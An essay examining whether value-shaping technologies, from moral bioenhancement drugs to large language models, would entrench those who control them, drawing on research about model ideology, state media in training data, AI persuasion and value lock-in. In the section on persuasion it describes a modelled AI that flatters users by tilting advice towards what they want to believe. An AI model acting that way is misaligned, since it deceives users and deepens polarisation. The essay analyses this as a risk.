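In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis argued that what people call man's power over nature is a power that some people have over others. The owner of an aeroplane can refuse to carry other people, and an air force can bomb them. Lewis expected science to master human nature eventually, and thought this would mean "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions". Most of the billions would be people not yet born, because a generation that could choose its descendants' values would still have power over them after it died.

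In *On the abolition of man*, the philosopher Carlsmith objects to Lewis that selling someone a service is very different from coercing them. A passenger who buys a plane ticket usually benefits, and the airline's power need not come at her expense. How well Lewis's view applies to a value-shaping technology therefore depends on whether people could buy it for themselves or would have it forced on them.

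Persson and Savulescu's goals seem to require force. In *Egalitarianism and moral bioenhancement*, Sparrow (2014) points out that people planning an attack with biological weapons are among the least likely to volunteer for a drug that makes them kinder. Voluntary treatment would also do little about climate change. Restraint requires sacrifice, so each person does better by letting others take the drug and restrain themselves. Persson and Savulescu accept that treatment would have to be compulsory. Sparrow suggests this would mean something like putting drugs in the drinking water or genetically modifying the whole next generation, and hardly anyone but a government could do either.

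The philosopher David DeGrazia has defended a more dispersed version, in which adults choose enhancements for themselves and their children, and the state pays for families that can't afford them. Conservative parents might choose an unusually strong sense of individual responsibility, and progressive parents might choose more compassion for people in need. If millions of families chose differently, no one would control the result.

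But families consider the society they live in when they choose. Sparrow notes that very altruistic people may find it harder to get rich in a competitive economy. Similarly, a tenant choosing traits for his daughter might worry that a questioning temperament would get her evicted, and hope that a respectful one would get her a job at the landlord's house. If most tenants chose respect, the next generation would be more deferential, even if no landlord had any say in the technology. So even if no single group controlled the technology, families' choices could still favour the traits that the existing order rewards.

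Governments and firms would also influence which enhancements people could choose from. DeGrazia wants the state to support research and regulate the companies that do it. This is sensible for safety, but it gives officials a lot of influence over which enhancements are sold.

However, some technologies are hard to control once they exist. The CIA tested LSD in the 1950s as a possible means of mind control, but by the late 1960s the drug was better known for its popularity with young Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. It probably didn't cause their opposition, but it didn't make them obedient either. Philosophers now debate whether psychedelics could serve as moral enhancers, and *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* sets out a plan for reviewing the arguments on both sides. The prediction that established powers will be in charge is much more likely to hold for compulsory national programmes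 than for anything as cheap as psychedelic mushrooms, which people can grow in a cupboard.

### What controllers would want

Lewis did not expect the controllers to serve the existing order. He believed that all the great civilisations shared a core of moral truth, which he called the Tao, and that teachers had always been subject to the morality they taught. His "conditioners", by contrast, would regard conscience as a product they could manufacture. A sense of duty couldn't guide them, because they would be deciding whether people should go on having one. They would be left with their own impulses, which Lewis attributed to such things as heredity, digestion and the weather.

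Controllers like these would have no loyalty to landlords, and might arbitrarily abolish rent or double it. Lewis thought that the generation with this power would throw off its ancestors' influence almost as thoroughly as it dominated its descendants. He feared that it would rule by whim, whereas in the controller argument it would preserve the existing order. The two views of inherited morality are also nearly opposite. Lewis thought that only an objective morality, binding on rulers and ruled alike, could prevent tyranny, but in the controller argument, inherited morality helps the powerful keep their power.

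Carlsmith replies that people can regard their values as natural phenomena and still hold them. Someone with the power to make herself love cruelty can refuse because she loves joy and doesn't want a cruel world. Lewis would say that she is then using her present values to judge those same values. Carlsmith accepts that she has to judge by the values she has, but sees nothing confused about this and says people were in the same position before they had any such power.

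The reply that controllers would keep their own values is a good answer to Lewis, but it strengthens the argument that they would preserve the existing order. They would presumably try to pass those values on, along with whatever beliefs they had absorbed about who deserves land and who should be grateful for it.

More selfish controllers would not need a very refined technology. Sparrow observes that a drug that made people more moral in any demanding sense would have to make them brave only in good causes and loving only towards what deserves love. Authoritarian governments would be satisfied with docility, which he thinks would be much easier to produce. A laboratory trying to improve people's characters might therefore first discover a way to pacify them, and its funders might accept that result.

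Sparrow also argues that a *bogus* science of moral enhancement could be dangerous. Rulers have often claimed that only they can be trusted with the national interest, and a laboratory report might make that claim more convincing. Some people might then call for giving the supposedly enhanced extra votes, or for reserving high office for them, as Plato wanted to reserve it for his guardians. This could happen without anyone lying, just as astronomers spent years seeing canals on Mars that weren't there, and a mistaken belief that a minister is more moral than other people would be harder to disprove. The belief that the enhanced deserve to rule would be a legitimating belief, and it could protect an elite even if the treatment did nothing.

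Different controllers might want different things. A landlord might want grateful tenants, while a factory owner might want those tenants to be ambitious enough to leave the land. A drug company might not care who owned the land as long as everyone bought the drug. Controllers can also misjudge their interests, or follow them on one question and ignore them on another, as the Swedish lottery winners did. If several groups had access to the technology, their efforts might partly cancel out. But competition between powerful groups protects other people best where those groups disagree, and the landlord and the factory owner would probably agree that nobody should go on strike.

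### Good intentions and inherited standards

Advocates of moral enhancement know that people disagree about morality. DeGrazia recommends that public policy promote only changes that every reasonable moral outlook would count as improvements. He includes socialism, libertarianism and moral conservatism among the reasonable outlooks and excludes apartheid and neo-Nazism. He lists sadism, weakness of will and serious prejudice against outsiders among the defects that reasonable outlooks agree on. Sparrow concedes that advocates have mostly been careful to make minimal claims, and that nearly everyone agrees about murder, rape and torture.

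Power can influence which views seem reasonable, which is a problem for DeGrazia's rule. In 1780 most educated Europeans would have counted the defence of slavery as a reasonable outlook, and many would not have counted support for votes for women as one. An enhancement programme that followed the rule then would have left both subjects alone, however sincerely its directors wanted to make people better. According to *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, some critics likewise think that the arguments of present-day advocates reflect the norms of the advocates' own social milieu.

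In a thought experiment, Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God machine" that would leave people alone until they were about to decide to do something seriously immoral, and would then change their minds. Suppose that white Virginians had built one in 1831. It would have stopped Nat Turner, whose rebels killed more than fifty people, including children, but it would have let people go on buying and selling slaves, which its makers considered ordinary business. The machine would have saved innocent lives by applying a rule that almost everyone still accepts, and it would also have ended one of the few threats that slaveholders took seriously.

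Persson and Savulescu, like DeGrazia, reply that ordinary upbringing has this problem too. Parents and teachers have to decide what to teach, and many of their ideas are products of power. That is true, so a biased source isn't an objection only to moral enhancement. But parents make different mistakes from one another, whereas a single national programme would spread the same mistake everywhere, including to the eccentric households that reformers tend to come from.

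Some enhancements might threaten a hierarchy. The philosopher Thomas Douglas has suggested reducing racial aversion, and an experiment found that the heart drug propranolol lowered people's bias on a test of unconscious racial attitudes. DeGrazia's list of defects includes failing to grasp how rich people still benefit from slavery and colonialism, and some business leaders would dislike a drug that corrected this failure.

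Reducing prejudice seems more threatening to the powerful than increasing altruism. In the American South, an ordinary slaveholder made much kinder could have become the benevolent master that Richard Furman thought the Golden Rule required. Compassion didn't lead many white abolitionists to demand equal rights, either. Sparrow adds that drugs such as ecstasy, which increase empathy, can lead people to neglect abstract principles and the claims of distant strangers. A landlord with more empathy for the people around him might sympathize mainly with other landlords.

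Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, propose improving the processes by which people reach moral judgments, on the theory that better processes make people more reliable across many questions. Such a treatment might help a landlord notice that he demands more evidence for bad news about landlords than for good news. This approach depends less on the controllers' values than strengthening a particular motive does, and it would be the most promising one if it worked. But someone who reasons carefully from what he learned at the landlord's school may only make those beliefs more consistent.

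The project may also favour the existing order by focusing on individuals' faults. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* lists the neglect of structural factors among the standard objections. Sparrow thinks that war, terrorism and climate change come largely from economic and political inequalities, and that removing the incentives for selfish behaviour would do more good than drugs. If high rents are making a district miserable, treating the tenants' anger and the landlord's meanness does not itself change the leases. An advocate could answer that people with better motives would change the leases themselves. Some would, but only if they saw that the leases were a problem.

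### Could people still object?

Suppose a landlord puts a drug in the village well that makes his tenants content with their rents. They are still free to hold a protest meeting, but nobody calls one. This lack of protest is the most worrying part of the controller argument, because a mistake normally gets corrected when the people it harms complain.

DeGrazia doubts that moral enhancement would usually threaten freedom. In his view, people act freely if they do what they prefer to do, identify with that preference, and would not, on careful reflection, feel alienated from the influences that led them to identify with it. A woman who takes a drug to control her temper and is glad of the result meets these conditions. The tenants might meet them too if the drug in their water makes them content with both their rents and being drugged, since they would not feel alienated from its influence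 even on careful reflection. DeGrazia's test is useful only when the technology leaves people's capacity for reflection intact.

Sparrow thinks people could lose their freedom even if the controllers never interfered with them. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master *could* interfere at any time. The God machine has the same power over a saint as over a murderer. Under Sparrow's reasoning, villagers would be dominated as soon as the landlord had the drug and the key to the well, even if he never used them. A villager who knew about the key might also hesitate to annoy him.

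Sparrow contrasts this with moral education, following the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Teachers use language, which commits them to giving reasons if pupils ask, and a pupil may eventually raise an objection that changes the teacher's mind. An injection involves no reasons for the recipient to dispute. Persson and Savulescu reply that small children can't resist learning their parents' language or religion any more than they could resist a drug.

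Sparrow admits that some upbringing is plain conditioning. The father who punishes questions about the inheritance is more like the landlord at the well than like a good mathematics teacher. An adult who asks her doctor for a pill and can stop taking it is in a much better position than that father's children. Whether people can answer back or refuse therefore matters more than whether the method is chemical. Carlsmith similarly emphasises consent, understanding and the freedom not to take part. He would welcome a thought experiment designed to change his mind, but not a direct adjustment to his brain.

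Choosing what kind of people will exist raises a different problem. Carlsmith compares altering the brain of Alice, who doesn't want new values, with creating Bob, who has the desired values from the start and is happy to be alive. He thinks Bob is as free as anyone else, because everybody's character has causes they didn't choose, and Bob still acts on his own reasons. This seems right, but a controller who wants to avoid complaints would much rather create Bob than alter Alice, because Bob never had other values that would lead him to object. Carlsmith recognizes this danger and gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself, which still looks like tyranny even though none of the copies has a grievance.

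People's ability to object would depend on how well the technology worked. Communist schooling in East Germany and Ohio's ban on German lessons both disappointed the governments that imposed them, and no existing drug is nearly as effective as the one in the landlord's well. A technology that worked weakly, or only on some people, would leave many people able to complain, some of them angrier than before.

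### Drugs for presidents

One of the earliest proposals for moral enhancement was aimed at political leaders. Kenneth Clark was a Black psychologist whose research on segregation the Supreme Court had cited when it ruled against segregated schools in 1954. In a speech in September 1971, as president of the American Psychological Association, he called for drugs to stop political leaders from misusing their power. In a passage included in Columbia University's oral history *Kenneth Clark* (2006), he wanted all powerful leaders, and everyone who hoped to become one, to "accept and use the earliest perfected form" of biochemical treatment.

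Clark told the journalist Oltmans (1974), in *On Growth*, that newspapers had invented the phrase "peace pill" and that he was calling for serious research. He thought treatment should begin with the powerful, not with criminals or "lower-status people", because only a few leaders could start a nuclear war. He believed democracies tended to choose leaders for their aggressiveness and for an insensitivity that people mistook for realism.

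Value-shaping technology doesn't have to serve the people in charge. Clark had spent his career fighting a racial hierarchy, and his proposal would have put presidents under more control than anyone else. But it needed the cooperation of the leaders it was meant to restrain. Time's *A Pill for Peace?* pointed out that if the drugs were voluntary, the leaders who most needed them would refuse, and that if they were compulsory, "the dispensers would become the dominators". Ambitious people would soon seek seats on a committee that could medicate the president.

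Clark's partial answer was an international research project, ideally under the United Nations, that no single country could dominate. He told Oltmans that it would be devastating if only one major power adopted the new approach while its rivals behaved as before. Such a project would have made it harder for one government to abuse the drugs, but it would also have given every government a chance to block them.

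No country ever adopted the plan. Meanwhile, American prisons and other public institutions were running programmes to modify the behaviour of people in their custody, until public protest and official investigations stopped them around the end of the decade. Institutions tried such methods on inmates and never on presidents, as we would expect if the controller argument were right. But this is weak evidence, because Clark's drug didn't exist for leaders to refuse, and ordinary people disliked the idea too. Clark told Columbia University's interviewer that about 90% of the press clippings he received were negative. The end of the prison programmes also shows that outsiders can sometimes stop an institution's experiments on people in its custody.

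Even if every leader had taken the drug, the distribution of power might not have changed much. Time quoted the psychologist Karl Pribram as saying that rational people start most wars, and concluded that the assumptions of whole cultures mattered more than the minds of individual leaders. A gentler landlord might forgive the widow her rent and repair the school roof. His tenants would be better off, and they would also have better reasons to think that landlords deserve gratitude.

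### Leaving the technology alone

If a society refused to develop such technologies, powerful people could still shape its values by other means, such as the landlord's school. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* grants that permitting biomedical enhancement could contribute to injustice, but argues that enhancement might also prevent or correct injustice, so forbidding it could leave some victims without a remedy. Carlsmith makes the broader point that if scrupulous people decline to influence the future's values, those values will depend on chance, natural selection and less scrupulous people.

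The existing order gets some protection whether or not the technology is used, so a critic has to compare the two cases. If nobody uses it, people can still correct their inherited biases through protest, argument and experience, which has been slow but has sometimes worked. A successful enhancement programme might correct one bias much faster, but if its directors were wrong, it might also leave people less able to notice the mistake. This is a reason to be much more cautious about a genetic change to a whole generation than about a drug that wears off overnight.

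Sparrow thinks moral enhancement would be too dangerous to attempt in a society without educated, powerful citizens who respect one another's rights, and probably unnecessary in a society that has them. Some advocates of enhancement say that humanity is on the brink of destroying the planet. De Melo-Martín similarly asks why anyone should trust such a species to manage the risks of enhancement.

The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because a society can be governed well enough to supervise a technology and still have serious moral blind spots. Britain in the 1780s had a lively press and an elected parliament, and it was also the largest slave-trading nation in the world. But supervisors who shared their society's blind spots would find those the hardest problems to catch. British officials in 1785 might have stopped a drug company from poisoning anyone without thinking to ask whether its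 customers should own slave plantations.

### Incumbents and newcomers

Revolutionaries might get control of the technology, and they would use it to destroy the existing order, which seems at first to refute the argument. Ordinary propaganda favors established rulers because it works best when it fits what people already think. A technology strong enough to overcome people's resistance would remove that advantage, so it would be as useful to a party that had just seized power as to a family that had ruled for three hundred years.

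But revolutionaries who gain power have their own position to defend. If Toussaint Louverture had had a drug that made people like plantation work, he would at least have been tempted to use it on Haiti's field workers. He could have told himself, with some justification, that the revolution depended on sugar.

The argument is therefore more convincing as a prediction that controllers will protect themselves than as a prediction that they will preserve the existing order. Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the people now in power will control the technology and a 20% chance that newcomers will. Each group is as likely to be selfish as well-meaning. Selfish controllers protect their own position 90% of the time, and well-meaning ones do so 60% of the time, mostly without noticing. Newcomers protect the old order only 10% of the time.

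| Assumptions | Chance that the technology protects the existing order | Chance that it protects whoever controls it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 62% | 75% |
| Newcomers have a 40% chance of control | 49% | 75% |
| As above, but outsiders can object, so well-meaning controllers protect themselves only 30% of the time | 50% | 60% |

In the last row, newcomers again have a 20% chance of control. Raising their chance makes the old order less likely to survive, but it doesn't help people who would be out of power under either group. Letting those people object helps them whichever group is in control, but only if that group is willing to listen.

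People who control a strong value-shaping technology that others can neither refuse nor counter will probably use it in ways that protect their own position and the inequalities they take for granted. This will preserve the existing order if they are already in power, as they almost certainly would be in a compulsory national programme. The prediction is much weaker for drugs that people choose for themselves and can stop taking. Inventors may also have quite different aims from governments, as Clark's proposal illustrates.

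The values spread by whoever controls the technology would not necessarily be bad. For example, a king who wanted to end blood feuds would have welcomed a drug that made revenge seem pointless. The drug would have secured his throne and saved many families, but it would not have helped the villagers who took it understand why revenge killing was wrong.

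## Does AI make the argument about controllers stronger?

Millions of people now ask AI systems about politics and history, whereas nobody has a drug that makes revenge seem pointless. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then train the models further to shape how they answer. A few companies build the systems that most people use, and some governments regulate what the systems may say, so AI looks like a value-shaping technology with identifiable controllers. It strengthens the argument about controllers if the systems carry powerful people's values, using them changes what people value, and the people in charge have reason to use that influence to protect their position.

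### Whose values do the systems carry?

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues compared 19 models from several countries. They use "ideology" in its neutral sense. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically important people in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how the writer seemed to feel about the person. Asking for descriptions is closer to ordinary use than asking a chatbot for its political opinions, which tend to change with the wording of the question.

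Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders much more favourably than American models answering in English did. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured people who stood for progressive values, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured people who stood for national sovereignty.

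The researchers did not measure what the creators themselves believed or try to identify what caused the differences. Their results give some support to the premise that controllers pass on their own morality, but very little to the premise that controllers use the technology to defend their position. Gemini's progressive leanings could easily come from values that people at Google take for granted, but they don't obviously protect Google's profits.

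A government can also influence models that it neither owns nor regulates. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a public collection of training text for passages from about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long passages from these articles in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, which was 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders or political institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

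To test whether such text affects a model's answers, the researchers gave an openly available model extra training. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democracy, which is a clear example of a legitimating belief. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The researchers warn in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence models more easily, so the same articles might matter less in ordinary training.

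American companies' models show the pattern this experiment would predict. Human raters compared answers from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to the same questions in Chinese and English. They found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but found no such difference on questions that weren't about China. Waight and her colleagues then examined 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. A later test with GPT-5.5 gave the same result.

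The comparison of countries shows only a correlation, and people in some of them may write approvingly about their governments for reasons other than media control. The Chinese experiment makes media control a more likely explanation. The researchers have no evidence that any government set out to influence the models. State media can afford to give their articles away, while many newspapers charge readers, and some have sued AI companies for copying their work. Similarly, in the story of the two chapels, one doctrine spread because somebody kept paying for its chapel's roof.

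The effect may be larger in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. The Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. A model trained on this text will learn a good deal of its Uyghur from state media.

### Rules about values

China's government tells developers directly which values to respect. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires them to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", a list of twelve official ideals that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The rules took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to systems that companies or universities use only for their own research.

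Chinese authorities still enforce controls on AI models' training data and output. In September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the makers of the country's main chatbots had tightened their review of training material and answers. A campaign that began in April also covered the safety of training data and AI content with "harmful values", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Because Xinhua is the state news agency, its reports are good evidence of what officials want but poor evidence of how well the campaign worked.

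China has also restricted some kinds of influence. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that the final rules forbid companies to use emotional manipulation to push people into irrational decisions. Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have required AI companions to follow the core socialist values too. A government can sincerely want to protect people from manipulative chatbots and still expect chatbots to support the government.

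The United States took a narrower approach in July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts. Companies could still sell other models to everyone else, but a company that wants government contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for all customers than to maintain a separate version for the government.

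The order gave neutrality some definition by calling diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology. A government may reasonably refuse to pay for a model that gives slanted answers, but an official who decides what counts as slanted has a conflict of interest whenever the answers concern his own government. Buyl and colleagues argue that any definition of neutrality relies on some ideology, and that laws requiring neutrality are therefore open to political abuse. They prefer rules that make developers disclose the choices that affect a model's values.

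All this is fairly good evidence that models carry values from the societies and institutions that produce them. The strongest evidence that a government can require particular values comes from China, where one set of rules covers every company that offers AI services to the public.

### Do they change what people value?

Talking to a chatbot can change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults across 707 political issues. A conversation changed opinions about 40–50% more than a short written message did. The most persuasive version moved people who had disagreed with it by about 26 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36–42% of the original effect remained.

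Tailoring arguments to the individual added little in these experiments. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Argyle et al. (2025) similarly found that AI messages changed people's attitudes and their support for candidates, but that neither personal tailoring nor conversation clearly worked better than a single general message. A ruler who wants to influence the public may therefore gain more from using AI to produce arguments cheaply than from using it to tailor them to each citizen.

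A chatbot can also influence people who aren't looking for advice. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant whose suggestions quietly favoured one side. Their essays moved towards that side, and so did the opinions they reported afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar changes in experiments with more than 2,500 people on subjects including the death penalty. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the effect.

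These are mostly opinions about policy, which can change while a person's moral values stay the same. A tenant who learns that a rent cap would reduce the number of houses in the district may turn against the cap and still care just as much about people who can't afford their rent. Hackenburg's finding that people were persuaded mostly by information fits this. People's views on the death penalty are closer to their moral values, but they also depend on beliefs about crime and wrongful convictions.

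A smaller experiment came closer to testing moral judgment. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions, and readers' judgments moved towards whichever answer they saw. Most said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. The experiment shows that a chatbot can affect how people judge an unfamiliar case, but not that it changed their idea of what matters.

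AI can also make people's opinions less extreme. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), 811 Americans talked with a chatbot about support for Ukraine for up to six minutes. The chatbot tried to move some of them to the middle of a seven-point scale. This reduced their polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with people who had a neutral conversation, and the difference was still there a month later. A second experiment, on immigration, with 838 people, compared the chatbot with human persuaders and a plain list of arguments. All three reduced polarisation by about 10 points, with no significant difference between them.

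The second result is less certain than the first. Everyone in that experiment started away from the middle, and every group received persuasion, so some of the movement might have happened anyway. Walter also found no effect on how much money people gave to someone who disagreed with them.

In the first experiment, the middle of the scale was to "keep the current level of support for Ukraine", so the chatbot reduced polarisation by persuading people to accept existing policy. Walter chose the middle for research purposes and used fact-checked arguments, but a government could use the same method to build support for its own policies, call it moderation, and believe that it was helping everyone.

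Effects in real politics are probably much smaller than in experiments. People in an experiment agree to pay attention and usually hear only one side, while voters in a campaign may ignore the message and also hear from rivals, relatives and the news. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that predictions about AI's influence on the 2024 elections were exaggerated, because reaching and persuading large numbers of voters is hard and personal circumstances influence votes more than AI content does. This is good evidence against a few clever messages swinging an election, but weaker evidence about a system that people consult every day for years. Mass use of chatbots began only in late 2022, so nobody yet knows how growing up with one affects people.

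A system that aims only to please its users could protect existing beliefs without anyone planning it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and user satisfaction. In the model, the AI tilts its advice towards what users would like to believe, and those who don't realise this mistake the flattery for information and become more polarised. A landlord who asks such a system whether he deserves his rents will get much the same answer as he gets from his dinner guests. His tenants will get a different answer, so flattery alone would not give the district a shared morality.

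### What would a ruling group do with cheap persuasion?

A group in power might be expected to use cheap persuasion to make everyone agree with it. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, shows why it might prefer a divided public. His mathematical model concerns a single yes-or-no policy, and it works as follows:

1. Each year, circumstances determine whether the ruling elite wants the policy or its opposite.
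2. The elite needs majority support to get its way. If the public is evenly split, the elite can choose.
3. The elite can pay to change public opinion. The cost grows faster than the size of the change, so one big shift costs more than two small ones.
4. Opinion stays where the elite leaves it until somebody pays to move it again.

An elite whose views may change next year has a reason to keep the public close to an even split, because it will have fewer people to persuade if it changes its mind. In Kunievsky's model, a single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards 50%. "Polarization" in the model means only that opinion is evenly divided, and people on the two sides needn't be extreme or hate each other.

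Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose that getting its way is worth 100 to the elite each year, and that changing the minds of 10% of the public costs 10, 20% costs 40, and 40% costs 160. The elite wants the policy this year, but there is a 50% chance that it will want the opposite next year, which is the final year. If 70% of the public support the policy, the elite could wait and, if it changes its mind, pay 40 next year to bring support down to half. The average cost of waiting is therefore 20. Lowering support to 63% now would cost about 4 and reduce next year's average cost to about 9, for a total of about 13.

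If support starts at 90%, preparing for a change would cost the elite about 53 on average. It would rather leave opinion alone and accept a 50% chance of losing 100, which is an average loss of 50. But if AI halves the cost of persuasion, preparing costs only about 27, so the elite lowers support to 77%, breaking up a consensus it would otherwise have left alone.

Competition can reverse this. Suppose a rival elite that always wants the opposite will govern next year. An evenly split public would be easy for the rival to win over. The first elite therefore has a reason to make the majority so large that overturning it would cost the rival more than 100. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". With the same invented numbers, the two situations lead to opposite choices:

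| Support at the start | Price of persuasion | Support that a lone elite chooses | Support if a rival governs next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Full | 63% | 82% |
| 70% | Half | 63% | 95% |
| 90% | Full | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | Half | 77% | 95% |

As persuasion gets cheaper, the majority has to be larger to be safe from the rival. At a quarter of the original price, even a unanimous public would be unsafe, because the rival could bring support down to half for about 63. Kunievsky's calculations over many years showed that very cheap persuasion pulled the public towards an even split under competition too, because neither side could secure a lasting majority.

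The result depends heavily on the elite's uncertainty about what it will want. If a lone elite has a majority and knows that it will always want the same policy, it has no reason to spend anything. This limits what the model can explain about common-sense morality. Landlords may want a toll road one year and oppose it the next, but every year they want tenants to believe that landlords deserve their land. In the model, they therefore have a reason to keep the district divided about roads, but no reason to weaken agreement about who should own the land.

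The model also leaves out much of what makes persuasion difficult. The public never resists, organises or works anything out for itself, and only the elite in power can change opinion. In the two-elite version, the elites want opposite things in every situation and take turns in power on a fixed schedule. A lone elite can't lose office, so the model is about getting policies through, not keeping power. Kunievsky adds that the elite could be benevolent. He shows what a calculating elite would gain by manipulating opinion, but provides no evidence that any elite has used AI this way.

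### Value lock-in

The most serious version of the controller argument concerns a change that later generations couldn't undo. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses the term "value lock-in" for a state in which one set of values stays entrenched for an extremely long time. Like Brown, he thinks the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. If the slaveholding societies of the eighteenth century had fixed their values permanently, people might still own slaves.

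Past rulers couldn't do this, partly because they died and their successors held different views. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that succession was one of the main weaknesses of totalitarian governments. Stalin's successors were less committed to his methods than he was, and Mikhail Gorbachev eventually let the system collapse. MacAskill argues that AI could remove this weakness. Software doesn't age, and people can copy it exactly, so an AI system could in principle pursue the same goals for as long as somebody maintained its computers.

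AI could also protect rulers without persuading anybody. If machines replaced bailiffs and magistrates, a widespread belief that evictions were shameful would no longer stop them, because there would be no officials to refuse. This may be a greater danger than persuasion, because it doesn't depend on whether chatbots can change people's moral values. But it would require AI that can replace officials and soldiers as well as clerks.

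Exact copying preserves the controllers' values only if they managed to give the AI the values they intended, and the evidence on state media shows that companies don't fully control what their models learn. A ruler might therefore entrench values that nobody chose. Rulers may also want to change their systems when circumstances change, and would then have to trust whoever makes the changes. These problems make a deliberate, perfect lock-in less likely, but an accidental one could be just as hard to reverse.

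A weaker kind of lock-in might happen without a ruler. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues suggested in 2025 that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. This loop could make common opinions even more common. If so, it would reinforce whatever common-sense morality the first models learned, including the parts that power had shaped.

### Counterweights

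Rival developers are the most obvious protection. In Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026), Buyl's co-author Tijl De Bie compares AI with the press. Newspapers aren't neutral either, and liberal democracies respond by protecting press freedom. De Bie wants governments to prevent AI monopolies instead of enforcing their own idea of balance. The simple model of copying supports this, because a norm spreads less far when a rival channel teaches the opposite.

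Competition does less to limit bias when rival companies train on the same text or follow the same rules. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, but both companies' models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues attribute this to training text that the companies had in common. Baidu and Alibaba also compete, and Buyl and colleagues found real differences between their models, but both companies have to follow Article 4.

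Open models, which anyone can download and modify, make it harder for one company or government to control every system. A tenants' union could train one on its own records of evictions. The landlord could train another on writing that favors his side, and he can probably afford more computers. In Waight's experiment, a few thousand articles were enough to change an open model's answers. Critics can therefore test and correct an open model, but propagandists can also use one to make their own.

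Developers can also publish the values they are aiming for. OpenAI has published a Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a constitution for its model Claude. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Outsiders can compare these documents with what the models do and complain about any differences. But each company writes its own document and can change it, and is unlikely to mention a bias it hasn't noticed.

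Public input would give other people a say in what the document contains. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules, and it showed less social bias in tests than a model trained on the company's own rules. This gave the public real influence, though the company still decided whom to ask and how to turn the votes into training.

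A vote also can't remove biases that most voters share. A representative panel of free Virginians in 1780 would probably have approved rules that let a chatbot help recover runaway slaves. Including slaves would have improved the panel more than adding more free Virginians.
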